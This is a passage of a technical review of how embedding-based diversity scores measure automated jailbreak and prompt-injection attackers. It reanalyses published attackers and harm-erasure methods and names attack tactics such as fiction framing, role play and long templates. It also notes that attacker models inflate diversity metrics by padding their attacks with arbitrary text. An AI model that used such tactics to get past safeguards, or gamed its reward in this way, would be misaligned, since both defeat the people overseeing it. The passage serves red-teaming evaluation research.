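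Adeola did the opposite of the style experiments, training an encoder with long rewrites of a passage as positives. On a separate collection of texts rewritten in many styles, the average similarity between versions of one text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Much of this rise probably has nothing to do with style, because training moved nearly everything closer together. The similarity between contradictory sentences, for example, rose from 0.30 to 0.80. A silhouette score, which compares the distances between versions of one text with their distances to other texts, rose only from 0.68 to 0.71.

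Training pairs can clearly shift the balance, but it favors content before any contrastive training begins. These experiments used ordinary text and short safety prompts, and Kim and colleagues list the absence of jailbreak prompts as a limitation. It is reasonable to infer that training has the same effect on tactics, and the inference is probably safer for tactics that are mostly phrasing than for elaborate role play.

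### Words that the harm brings with it

Prompts that ask for a phishing email will nearly all contain words like "email" and "bank", whatever tactic they use. A fiction tactic has no fixed vocabulary, since one prompt can mention a novel and another a film script or a game. Prompts for one harm might therefore have similar embeddings simply because they repeat the same few words.

The words that name the harm also tend to be rare. The information in a word is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the word's relative frequency. A word that accounts for one in 100 words of ordinary text carries 6.6 bits, and one that accounts for one in 100,000 carries 16.6. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, argue from theory that contrastive training gives more weight to informative words. Their experiments with various encoders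 and datasets, using two measures of a word's influence, support this. Training seems to amplify the same words that name the harm, so its effect is hard to separate from that of vocabulary.

The word counts in the table are one way to separate the explanations. TF-IDF n-grams have no contrastive training, yet they scored lowest when a wrong option had the same topic, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. However, function words did almost as badly, at 14.5 percent, and counts of words such as "the" and "you" include no rare topic words. A wrong option that is close to a paraphrase can share many of the small words as well as the rare ones. Wegmann and colleagues also note that the wrong option in their test usually shares many words with the anchor. These tests show that shared text makes embeddings similar, but they don't show that rare words are responsible.

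The prompt pairs in *Safe-Embed* show more about the effect of single words. One group changes the target of an act, as in gutting a fish and gutting a human, and has an average similarity of 0.486. Changing that noun lowers similarity more than adding a video game to the car theft, which leaves it at 0.592. For prompts about discrimination, changing the action gives a similarity of 0.371, and changing the group of people gives 0.531. Some words therefore affect similarity far more than others, and the words for the requested action seem to have a large effect.

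The encoders evidently respond to what words mean in context, not just to which words the prompts share. In another group of pairs, the two prompts use the same word in different senses, and in a further group, one uses a word literally and the other figuratively. Because these prompts overlap in wording, an encoder that only compared words would place them close together. Their average similarities were 0.419 and 0.359, among the lowest of the ten groups.

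Kim and colleagues also measured how well encoders group harmful prompts by category. For each of 939 prompts in 12 categories, they found the ten nearest neighbors and counted how many belonged to the same category. The share was high for leaks of personal information and for stereotypes, and low for disinformation and hate speech. They attribute the low shares to the breadth of those categories. This is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' data, where malware requests scattered across clusters. The high shares may partly reflect sentence patterns. The example privacy prompts ask for a named colleague's email address or phone number, and the example stereotype prompts mostly ask why some group is stupid or rude. Such prompts would be close together even if the encoder did not represent harm.

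For jailbreak prompts, the evidence on vocabulary is indirect. The low similarity that Hossain and colleagues measured for Zulu translations could come from the loss of shared words or from an encoder that represents Zulu poorly. A better test would compute TF-IDF vectors for the crossed set and compare $s_H$ with $s_T$. If the gap were about as large as with the neural encoders, shared vocabulary would be enough to explain it. Another test would reword each request with different synonyms for each tactic, which should shrink the gap if shared vocabulary causes it.

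### How much of the prompt each part takes up

A rough model shows how length would combine with the other two causes. Suppose that a prompt's embedding is the sum of a vector for the tactic's text and a vector for the request, at right angles to each other. Let $a$ be the total weight of the tactic's words and $b$ the total weight of the request's words. Let $\rho_T$ be the cosine similarity between two wordings of one tactic, $\rho_H$ the same for two wordings of one request, and let different tactics or different requests have similarity 0. Then

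$$s_H = \frac{b^2 \rho_H}{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad s_T = \frac{a^2 \rho_T}{a^2 + b^2}$$

and the harm dominates as long as $b^2 \rho_H > a^2 \rho_T$. Training that favors informative words increases $b$. A harm whose prompts repeat the same vocabulary has a high $\rho_H$. Adding text to the tactic increases $a$, and this is what eventually reverses the inequality.

For example, if a 15-word request appears unchanged in every prompt, $\rho_H = 1$. If each of its words also counts three times as much as a word of the tactic, $b = 45$. When the attacker uses a fixed template, $\rho_T$ is also 1, and the tactic dominates once the template is longer than 45 words. When the attacker rewrites the tactic each time and $\rho_T$ is only 0.2, the tactic has to be longer than $45/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 100$ words to dominate. These numbers are invented, and real encoders don't add up words like this, but the model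 predicts that the tactic should dominate when templates are long, and at a shorter length when the attacker copies the template word for word.

Adeola found something similar in ordinary text. A language model made two versions of each passage, a near-copy with one fact changed and a rewrite that kept all the facts. In one example, the near-copy replaces a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. Before any further training, the encoder F2LLM-v2-80M rated the near-copy as more similar to the original in 99.58 percent of 8,327 test cases. The average similarity was 0.992 for near-copies and 0.827 for rewrites. The originals average 116 words, so when more than a hundred words stay the same, changing one important word hardly moves the embedding. This encoder takes its vector from the last token of the text, so the effect can't come from averaging over all the words.

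This comparison puts the rewrites at a disadvantage because they are long, averaging 574 words, and the gap between near-copy and rewrite grew from 0.12 for the least expanded rewrites to 0.22 for the most expanded. Changing a fact also alters a passage less than changing the request alters a prompt. Magnesium and beryllium are both metals, so exchanging one for the other keeps the passage on the same subject. Two jailbreak prompts with the same template but unrelated requests would probably score below 0.992. Kim and colleagues report a closer case, in which GPT-4 wrote five harmless versions of each of the 939 harmful prompts by changing a few words. The average similarity between a prompt and its nearest harmless version was 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder.

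The results for individual style features in Wegmann and colleagues' test fit the same pattern. Their best model picked the style match 69 percent of the time for formality, which can affect a whole sentence, but only 4 percent of the time for contractions, which affect a few characters. Direct training can partly offset this. The version of StyleDistance trained only on synthetic examples, which included contractions, reached 22 percent on the contraction test.

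Unlike contractions, role play changes what a prompt says. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied differences in content, using product ideas such as a measuring cup for blind people. It distinguishes an idea's core mechanism (how it works) from its implementation (the particular devices or materials) and its supporting functions. A language model wrote two variants of each source idea, each keeping some of these parts and changing others. Twelve engineers, three for each of four design problems, chose the variant they judged closer to the source. The table covers the 212 cases in which most of the engineers chose the variant designed to be closer, and shows how often the encoder text-embedding-3-small also ranked that variant closer.

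| Closer variant keeps | Other variant keeps | Cases | Encoder agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism, not implementation | Implementation, not mechanism | 31 | 81% |
| Mechanism, not supporting function | Supporting function, not mechanism | 33 | 79% |
| Mechanism, not implementation | Neither | 36 | 94% |
| Mechanism and implementation | Neither | 40 | 60% |
| Mechanism and implementation | Mechanism only | 35 | 3% |
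| Mechanism and supporting function | Mechanism only | 37 | 5% |

*StructSim* warns in its introduction that embeddings overemphasize surface features. The direct conflicts don't support this very well, because the encoder's choice matched the mechanism about four times out of five. The last two rows are stranger because the encoder was almost always wrong, whereas one that couldn't detect the difference would be right about half the time.

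A likely reason is wording. A variant that changes only the implementation can copy the rest of the source nearly word for word, while a variant that keeps everything has to be reworded to count as a variant. The encoder would then be placing the near-copy closer to the source, as in Adeola's experiment. This would also explain the 60 percent result in what should be the easiest comparison. It is a guess, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many words the variants share with their sources.

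*StructSim* can't show whether purpose outweighs mechanism, the nearest equivalent of harm outweighing tactic, because all the ideas for one problem have the same purpose. It is more relevant to scores computed within a single harm. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues started with 40 ideas for each problem and chose ten more from a pool of 60. One method picked the ideas whose embeddings were furthest from anything already in the set, and the other used their own measure, which breaks each idea into parts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the engineers rated the novelty of the embedding method's choices at 2.12 on average and the other method's at 3.37. Embedding distance was a poor guide to new approaches even with the purpose fixed, so fixing the harm may not be enough to make a diversity score measure tactics.

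The closest evidence on length in attack texts is still Damianakis and Psounis's finding that an instructed encoder grouped prompts by repeated wrapper. Neither they nor Song and colleagues varied the length of a template around a fixed request. This could be tested simply by putting the requests from the crossed set in templates of 20 to 500 words and finding the length at which $s_T$ overtakes $s_H$. Repeating the test with reworded templates would show how much of the effect depends on exact copying.

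Such a test would have to account for the encoders' input limits. Some encoders accept only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and software often cuts off the rest. If a long template comes before the request, the cutoff may remove the request entirely, and prompts that share the template but ask for different harms will then have identical embeddings. Software can instead embed a long text in chunks and average the results. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that switching between these two methods changed which style encoder performed best on texts in several languages. The length at which a template outweighs the request in the embedding could therefore depend on the software as well as the encoder.

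## What happens to published claims of strategy diversity

Suppose an attacker writes five prompts by rewording a single prompt, so that all five share a harm and a tactic. In the crossed experiment of Song and colleagues, with the Déjà Vu tactics and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, such a set scores $1 - 0.717 = 0.283$ on average. The attacker can add variety in two ways:

- If it keeps the harm and uses five different tactics, the score rises to $1 - 0.649 = 0.351$.
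- If it keeps the tactic and asks for five different harms, the score rises to $1 - 0.347 = 0.653$.

The second set uses one tactic throughout, yet it scores nearly twice as high as the set with five tactics.

Most real sets vary in both. Let $p_H$ be the share of pairs that differ in harm and $p_T$ the share that differ in tactic. If the two effects add up, which is the assumption most favorable to the tactic, then

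$$D \approx 0.283 + 0.370\,p_H + 0.068\,p_T$$

On a large benchmark, nearly all pairs differ in harm, so $p_H$ is close to 1 for every attacker. An attacker that never changes its tactic then scores about 0.65, and one that never repeats a tactic scores at most about 0.72. Differences in tactics can therefore change the pooled score by at most about 0.07.

A slightly wider range of harms can also hide a large loss of tactics. If an attacker goes from five equally common tactics to one, its diversity score falls by about 0.054. A rise of 15 percentage points in the share of prompt pairs that differ in harm offsets that drop.

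### Which pairs a score compares

This problem most affects claims about attackers that choose their own harms. Two such methods use a formula, given by Wang and colleagues, that sums the negative cosine similarities between a new prompt and the other prompts. One is curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), which trains an attacker to find harmful responses of any kind and rewards it for prompts unlike its earlier ones. These methods don't hold $p_H$ fixed, so a higher score could come from new harms, new tactics or both. When the formula is also part of the training reward, the equation above implies that the attacker gains about five times as much from a new harm as from a new tactic.

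Comparisons on a shared benchmark are safer. If two attackers each write ten prompts for the same 520 harms, $p_H$ is identical for both, so a difference in their scores can't come from the choice of harms. The absolute score is still little guide to tactics, and scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because one list of harms may be more varied than another. Small differences between attackers are also hard to interpret, because the whole effect of tactics is only about 0.07, and differences in prompt length or in how openly each attacker states the request could easily have a larger effect.

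A shared benchmark offers less protection when the score covers only successful attacks, as in *RedTopic*. Two attackers that start from the same list may then be scored on different harms. With five successful prompts per harm, $p_H$ is 0.92 for an attacker that succeeds on 10 harms and 0.98 for one that succeeds on 50. By the equation, this difference adds about 0.024 to the second attacker's score, over a third of the most that tactics could add. The gap would be larger if most of the first attacker's successes were on a few harms.

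*NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical claim about strategy diversity. It presents a multi-turn attacker, which spreads a request over several messages, and reports diversity scores of 0.35 on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.38 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier attacker, ActorAttack, scored 0.27 and 0.30 on the same models. From these and similar scores, the paper concludes that its attack strategies are "markedly more diverse".

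Whether the conclusion follows depends partly on which pairs of dialogues the score compares. If it pools dialogues for many harms, a lead of 0.08 is slightly more than tactics could contribute in the equation above, so something other than tactics is probably involved, assuming the scales are comparable. If it compares only dialogues for the same harm, new harms can't explain the lead.

NEXUS builds its dialogues around different topics related to the harm, and it discards a topic whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one it has already accepted. The dialogues therefore differ in subject matter by design, which would raise an embedding-based diversity score even if every dialogue used the same strategy. This makes the scores weak evidence that its strategies are diverse.

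Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed the problem in their own results. They train an attacker to write attacks for each goal on a long list. Their evaluation averages over pairs of attacks from the same step, and each step has one attack per goal, so apparently every pair has different assigned goals. A simpler version of their attacker did well on the usual diversity metrics, but when they read its attacks, they found that it often used a fairly small set of tactics. In one example, two attacks with different harms both ask for a satirical opinion piece.

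They therefore added a second score, computed after removing the directions that the goals occupy in the embeddings. The results for prompt injection, where the goals were mostly harmless instructions such as adding a link to a response, show how much the two scores can differ:

| Attacker | Ordinary score | Score with goal directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, prompted with one example | 0.23 | 0.78 |
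| Trained on goals, one attack at a time | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Trained on sequences of attacks, with a reward for ordinary distance | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on sequences of attacks, with a reward for distance after removal | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training hardly changed the attackers' diversity on the ordinary score but reduced it by 21 to 36 percent on the second score. An ordinary score can therefore stay almost level while attacks become more alike in other ways. The differences among the three trained attackers are within the spread of the runs (three for each method), so the table gives little evidence about which kind of training is better.

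### What a within-harm score protects against

A within-harm score sets $p_H$ to zero, so an attacker can't raise it by adding harms. Song and colleagues take their basic formula from TROJail, a multi-turn attacker whose developers score diversity within each harm. The formula compares the messages the attacker sends at the same turn in different conversations about one harm, then averages over turns and harms.

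This kind of score can support a claim that an attacker varies its attempts at each harm, but it doesn't show that the tactics vary. Tava, who uses a within-harm score, found that it also depends on the length of the attacks. Before training, the average distance between attacks on one harm was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. Training made the attacks 16 percent longer in one run and about twice as long in the other two.

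Some of the lost diversity could therefore be an effect of length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 68 to 72 percent of their original spread, rather than 61 to 63 percent. Length seems to account for roughly a fifth of the loss. It could account for more, because the band for the longest attacks has no upper limit, and trained attacks in that band may still be longer than untrained ones. The uncertainty ranges for the matched comparison all stay below 100 percent, so some real narrowing probably remains.

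The same experiment gives a rough check on whether within-harm spread follows tactics. Tava assigned each successful training attack to one of seven families, such as role play or hypothetical framing. By the end of the first run, 79 percent of successful attacks used hypothetical framing. In the third run, the most common family accounted for 32 percent, and three others accounted for between 17 and 30 percent each. Yet the attackers from these two runs kept almost the same share of their original spread, at 64 and 62 percent.

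If the within-harm score mainly measured tactics, the first attacker should have lost much more than the third. But the comparison is loose. Tava assigned each attack to the family whose short description, out of seven, was nearest in embedding space. It used the same encoder that measured the spread, and no person checked the labels. The labels also cover successful attacks on the training harms, while the spread covers all valid attacks on a separate set of harms. Human labels for a few hundred of these attacks would make this a much better test.

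Embedding distance is better evidence that an attacker became repetitive than that its strategies became more varied. If the distance between prompts for the same harm drops sharply and length doesn't explain the drop, the prompts have become more alike in some respect, probably including their tactics. But the distance can also rise when the attacker may only have changed the names, places and props in its stories.

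### Ten attackers scored again

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the choice of score changes a published comparison. They collected attacks from nine existing attackers and their own, CoFiBreak, with ten attempts at each of the 520 harms in AdvBench. They scored every attacker within and across harms, both before and after harm erasure, which removes the embedding directions that reveal which harm a prompt requests. The last column of the table shows each attacker's rank on the across-harm score before and after erasure.

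| Attacker | Within-harm | Across-harm | Within-harm, erased | Across-harm, erased | Across-harm rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 0.2210 | 0.4079 | 0.2361 | 0.2587 | 1 → 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.2537 | 0.4056 | 0.1706 | 0.1928 | 2 → 8 |
| TROJail | 0.2432 | 0.3933 | 0.3500 | 0.3402 | 3 → 2 |
| X-Teaming | 0.2672 | 0.3830 | 0.2119 | 0.2087 | 4 → 7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.2685 | 0.3723 | 0.2119 | 0.2433 | 5= → 4 |
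| CoFiBreak | 0.2735 | 0.3723 | 0.3438 | 0.3633 | 5= → 1 |
| GOAT | 0.2663 | 0.3668 | 0.2196 | 0.2231 | 7 → 5 |
| ActorAttack | 0.1620 | 0.3648 | 0.1343 | 0.2103 | 8 → 6 |
| SEMA | 0.1034 | 0.3378 | 0.1432 | 0.1741 | 9 → 9 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.0676 | 0.3049 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 10 → 10 |

These scores use the halved scale and the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so they aren't comparable with the 0.653 and 0.351 in the worked example. Scores from before and after erasure aren't comparable with each other either, because erasure changes the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them. Four of the within-harm scores go up after erasure. The order of the attackers within each column is more informative.

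Without erasure, even ADV-LLM has three quarters of the top across-harm score. With erasure, its score falls from 0.3049 to 0.0042, so almost all of the measured variety in its attacks came from the harms in the benchmark. Erasure also moves Jailbreak-R1 from second to eighth and CoFiBreak from joint fifth to first. A paper using the ordinary across-harm score would have ranked Jailbreak-R1 among the most diverse attackers. Jailbreak-R1's training rewarded ordinary embedding distance between attacks on one harm, so it may have learned to vary the wording of the request more than the tactic around it.

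The ordinary within-harm score avoids the worst of this. Without erasure, it puts CoFiBreak first and ADV-LLM far behind in last place. But it ranks TROJail sixth, and erasure moves TROJail to first. The request shared by each pair of prompts adds a common part to both embeddings, which makes them more similar. This effect is probably stronger for attackers that state the request openly, so a within-harm score can depend on how visible the harm is even though it never compares two different harms.

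Erasure also makes the two ways of choosing pairs agree more closely. It raises the rank correlation between the within-harm and across-harm orders from 0.41 to 0.89, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This is the expected result if differences between harms caused much of the earlier disagreement. However, ten attackers are few for a correlation, and both erased columns depend on the same eraser, so any distortion it introduces could make them look more consistent than they are.

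Such a distortion is a concern on AdvBench because MiniLM's embeddings have 384 coordinates, fewer than the 520 harms. The average embeddings for the harms can therefore differ in all 384 directions, and an eraser that removed all those directions would make every prompt's embedding identical and give every attacker a score of 0. The actual scores aren't 0, so the erasure was almost certainly incomplete. It may also have removed a good deal of information about tactics.

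The results on HarmBench are a useful check because Song and colleagues use only 159 of its harms, so an eraser fitted to those can remove at most 158 directions. Jailbreak-R1 again falls, from first to fourth, and CoFiBreak again rises, from seventh to second. TROJail moves from third to first. Jailbreak-R1 falls as far as eighth place only on AdvBench, so that ranking shouldn't carry much weight.

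ADV-LLM also bears on the earlier prediction that a long template should outweigh a short request. Its AdvBench attacks have an average cosine similarity of about 0.86 when they share a harm and about 0.39 when they don't. After erasure, the average across harms rises to about 0.99, so ADV-LLM evidently wraps nearly the same text around every request. If that text dominated the embedding, attacks on different harms would be close together even before erasure, but they aren't.

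ADV-LLM has the lowest ordinary score of the ten, as the prediction implies, but 0.3049 is far from 0, probably because its repeated text is too short. Song and colleagues count an average of 122 tokens per HarmBench attack for everything ADV-LLM reads and writes, so the text around the request can't be much longer than a paragraph. In the rough model that weighs the tactic's words against the request's, a similarity of 0.39 means the repeated text has at most about 0.8 times the weight of the request. Doubling its length would raise the similarity to 0.72 and lower the score to 0.14.

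ADV-LLM is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test the most important part, whether a longer template reverses the order. With a short template, an attacker can reuse almost the same text for 520 harms and still get an ordinary score.

CoFiBreak's first place needs a different caution. Song and colleagues rewarded it during training for distance between embeddings after harm erasure, so it was likely to do well on a similar score. The training used a different encoder, text-embedding-3-large, so the result shows somewhat more than that CoFiBreak met its training target. But on the erased scores alone, it has no clear lead over TROJail, which comes close on AdvBench and is slightly ahead on HarmBench, even though Song and colleagues describe TROJail's training as mostly aimed at attack success.

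A separate count of tactics better supports CoFiBreak's claim of strategy diversity. Song and colleagues labeled successful HarmBench attacks with the dictionary of 397 tactics and counted how many distinct ones each attacker used. They compared attackers at equal numbers of successful attacks, since a larger sample would contain more tactics by chance. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct tactics as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also used more distinct tactics than TROJail and the other three attackers in the comparison.

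Comparing the embedding scores with this count shows which of them come closest to measuring tactics. On HarmBench, CoFiBreak's ordinary across-harm score is only 1.10 times SEMA's, while its ordinary within-harm score is 2.08 times as high and its erased across-harm score 1.84 times. The last two ratios are close to the 1.6 to 2.0 found by counting tactics, but this may be partly luck, because a ratio of distances and a ratio of counts don't measure the same thing. Still, the ordinary across-harm score makes the two attackers look almost equal, even though CoFiBreak uses far more tactics than SEMA.

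The count isn't entirely independent of embeddings or of the training. To label a message, Song and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to select the 20 nearest entries in the dictionary, and GPT-4o-mini then chose among them. That encoder had the highest ratio of harm effect to tactic effect in the crossed experiment, so the harm in a message could influence which tactics were available as labels. Some entries also fit only certain harms. In addition, training rewarded CoFiBreak for using a mix of seven broad strategies, as judged by a language model. Its advantage may be somewhat smaller if people did the counting.

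### Whether embeddings miss the tactic or the topic

Two groups have proposed replacements for the embedding score. Wang and colleagues doubt that embedding distance captures either attack style or risk category, so they label each attack with a style and a category and score how well an attacker covers the grid of combinations. *RedTopic* argues that embeddings miss the topic and that topic diversity needs its own measure. But if embeddings respond mainly to the harm, as the crossed experiment found, they should capture topic better than anything else about a prompt.

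Wang and colleagues' grid has the advantage of measuring harm and tactic separately. An attacker that uses one style on fourteen categories fills only one column. Their method covers 27.63 percent more of the grid than earlier methods, but they train their attackers to fill it, so this doesn't show how much an embedding score would have missed. The grid also ignores variety within a cell. A money laundering attack and an arson attack in the same style fall in one cell and count as one kind of attack.

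*RedTopic* tests embeddings directly. It compares prompts that put many topics into one template with prompts that put one topic into many templates. It scores both with an ordinary sentence encoder and with embeddings from three safety classifiers (models trained to detect harmful content). Each of the first two rows of the table gives the range over three sets.

| Prompts | Sentence encoder | LLaMA-Guard | DuoGuard | Qwen3Guard |
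| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One template, many topics | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.12–0.26 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

With the sentence encoder, the sets with one template score 0.24 on average and those with one topic score 0.41. Compared with the set that varies in both, fixing the template lowers the score by about 0.32 and fixing the topic lowers it by about 0.14. The template therefore matters roughly twice as much as the topic, which is the reverse of the crossed experiment.

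Three differences between the experiments could explain this:

- The templates are probably much longer than the requests. *RedTopic* describes template-based attack collections as relying on elaborate templates, and this is the case in which repeated text should outweigh the harm.
- A topic here is a category such as malware or economic harm. The sets with "one topic" can contain many different harms, which raises their scores.
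- The score compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbors, while the crossed experiment averages over all pairs. A prompt that has a few near-copies gets a low score even if the rest of the set is very different.

The second explanation fits the uneven results. The economic harm and malware sets score about 0.50 and 0.49, while the health advice set scores 0.26, which is within the range for a single template. If the malware set covers many different requests and the health set only a few, their scores would differ even if their templates were equally varied. Grouping the same prompts by specific request would show how much of the reversal remains.

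Both complaints can be right if they apply to different prompts. When a prompt is fluent and its request is easy to detect, the ordinary score mostly reflects the harm, so it can miss a change of style, as Wang and colleagues argue. When a long template contains a short request, the score mostly reflects the template and can miss a change of topic, as *RedTopic* argues. Wang and colleagues' broader point, that distance guarantees neither kind of variety, holds in both cases because one number can't show whether the style or the topic has changed.

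Within a given set of prompts, though, the score is less likely to miss a loss of variety in harms than a loss of variety in tactics. With the values from the crossed experiment, a fall of 0.1 in the share of pairs with different harms lowers the score by 0.037. The share of pairs with different tactics would have to rise by 0.54 to offset this, which is hardly possible if the attacker already uses several tactics. For prompts from such an attacker, the problem *RedTopic* raises is much less serious than the problem with tactics.

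*RedTopic* finds the reverse pattern in published attacks as well. It compares CRT with one of the two subsets of Wild-Jailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks written by people. For successful attacks against Qwen-Turbo, the sentence score is 0.08 for the subset and 0.43 for CRT. The topic score, which uses LLaMA-Guard, is 0.08 for the subset and 0.01 for CRT. A tester who relied on the sentence score would call CRT over five times as diverse, although its attacks cover a much narrower range of topics.

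Long templates can't explain every such case. CALM, another attacker that chooses its own harms, writes prompts of at most 40 tokens in *RedTopic*'s experiments. Against GPT-4o, its sentence score is 0.46, close to the 0.52 of *RedTopic*'s own attacker, but its topic score is 0.01 compared with 0.14. In the examples, CALM repeatedly writes short stories about assassins and changes the places, victims and equipment. These details move the embeddings apart without adding a new category of harm or, as far as the examples show, a new tactic.

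The topic score fully separates sets with many topics from sets with one only when it uses LLaMA-Guard. With the other two safety classifiers, DuoGuard and Qwen3Guard, the ranges overlap. The embedding covers the target model's response as well as the prompt, so part of the difference in scores may come from what the target wrote. *RedTopic* also trained its attacker on the topic score, just as CALM's training rewarded variety in wording, so each attacker does well on the measure it was trained to raise.

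Beutel and colleagues write that attacks from one of their baselines, which uses CRT's curiosity reward, had "seemingly high diversity" by their metrics but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. This fits CRT's low topic score. But the averages they report for the baseline aren't high, so it isn't a clear example of a misleading score. The baseline averages 0.08 on the ordinary score and 0.21 with the goal directions removed, compared with 0.24 and 0.67 for an untrained attacker. Of the six attackers in the comparison, only one, trained purely for success, scores lower.

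Perhaps they meant that it looked diverse beside that attacker, which scored 0.02 and 0.05. The baseline's results also varied a lot between training runs, so some examples may have come from a run with a higher score. The remark is based on reading examples, not on a count of tactics, and it doesn't specify whether the attacks shared a harm, a tactic or both. Training didn't reward the baseline for pursuing its assigned goals, so its attacks could easily have converged on one kind of harm as well as one tactic.

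Beutel and colleagues provide firmer evidence that distance can grow without any useful variety. They found that an attacker can easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, and they had to add a length penalty to discourage this.

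## Removing the harm from the embedding

Harm erasure edits the embeddings and leaves the sentence encoder unchanged. If the harm and the tactic affect different directions of an embedding, a tester can remove the harm's directions before comparing prompts.

Suppose an encoder has four coordinates. Two record the harm with a weight of 3, and two record the tactic with a weight of 1. The four prompts from the grid would then have these embeddings:

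| Prompt | Harm | Tactic | Embedding | Without the harm coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Phishing email | Fiction | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | Phishing email | Claimed authority | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | Car theft | Fiction | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | Car theft | Claimed authority | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each full embedding has a squared length of 10. A and B share a harm, so their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. A and C share a tactic, so their similarity is 1/10 = 0.1. Deleting the harm coordinates changes these similarities to 0 and 1, respectively. The diversity score of A and C falls from 0.9 to 0, as it should for two prompts that use the same tactic, and the score of A and B rises from 0.1 to 1.

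Real encoders don't reserve coordinates for the harm. Its directions run diagonally across hundreds of coordinates, so deleting them requires a projection. Let the columns of a matrix $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the harm's directions. The erased embedding is

$$e' = e - QQ^\top e$$

$Q^\top e$ measures how far $e$ extends along each harm direction. Multiplying by $Q$ turns those lengths back into a vector, which the formula subtracts from $e$. The result depends on how the tester finds $Q$.

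### Directions from example requests

Beutel and colleagues proposed this for red teaming in December 2024. They use OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to embed the example request that comes with each goal in their data, then apply a QR decomposition to the examples in a batch to get perpendicular directions. In effect, this keeps the direction of the first example, subtracts from the second whatever lies along the first, keeps the direction of the remainder, and continues through the batch. Each example adds one direction unless it is a combination of earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues then subtract each attack's projection onto these directions and treat the remainder as the attack's style.

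They use the remainder for both training and evaluation. In training, the attacker makes several attempts at one goal, and part of its reward is one minus the similarity between the new attempt's remainder and the closest earlier one. In evaluation, they average over pairs of remainders. The table gives the results for three of their attackers on the jailbreak task, with the spread over three training runs.

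| Attacker | Ordinary score | Score with goal directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Trained on sequences of attacks, with a reward for ordinary distance | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on sequences of attacks, with a reward for distance after removal | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Rewarding distance after removal raises the second score from 0.38 to 0.48 and hardly changes the ordinary score. If the ± values are standard deviations, that rise is about 1.2 standard errors, and the corresponding rise for prompt injection, from 0.50 to 0.62, is about 1.4. Seeing a rise in both settings strengthens the evidence, but three runs per method are too few to rule out chance. Training also rewarded the quantity that the second score measures, so even a reliable rise would mainly show that the attacker had learned to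 increase it.

One of the published examples suggests that trivial edits account for some of the increase. The attacker's goal in this example is harmless, to get the model to name the capital of Australia. The attacker trained on distance after removal makes nearly the same request in its tenth attempt as in its first, but turns a question into an instruction and adds a short slogan. An edit like this affects the similarity more once the shared request is removed, but it is hardly a new tactic.

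The example requests also have their own style. One addresses any AI that might read it, and another has a heading that labels it as instructions. If the examples in the four-coordinate encoder were A and C, which both use fiction, instead of plain requests, projection would reduce A and C to zero vectors, which have no direction to compare. B and D would still be identical after projection, so the method would work for claimed authority and fail for fiction.

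Real attacks rarely match an example exactly, but they can come close. In two of the published prompt injections, the untrained attacker's first attempt repeats the example almost word for word. Subtracting the example's embedding then leaves a tiny remainder that reflects details such as capital letters. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this remainder counts as much as a large one would. This may partly explain why the untrained attacker has the highest score after removal, 0.78. If so, some of the drop to between 0.50 and 0.62 after training came from attackers copying the examples less rather than from a loss of variety.

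The projection can also fail when an attack doesn't ask for its assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues say that their jailbreak attackers often largely ignored the goal. The projection removes only the goals in the batch, so if an attacker switches to a harm that those goals don't cover, that harm stays in the remainder and counts as a change of style.

### Directions from the attacks themselves

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes a general eraser that uses labeled data to find the directions to remove. For jailbreaks, the data are the attacks and the labels are their harms. The method guarantees that, after erasure, no linear classifier (one that predicts a label from weighted sums of the coordinates) can predict the harm better than a classifier that gives the same answer for every prompt.

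Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average embedding is the same for every harm. Half of the proof uses the fact that, for any convex loss, including the usual ones, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each prompt's embedding were replaced by the average for its harm. If those averages are equal, the replacement gives every prompt the same embedding, so the classifier has no way to tell the harms apart.

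The method first whitens the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It then removes the directions in which the harm averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \bar{x})$$

Here $W$ whitens, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, $P$ projects onto the directions to remove, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the embeddings. Among edits of this linear kind that make the averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance.

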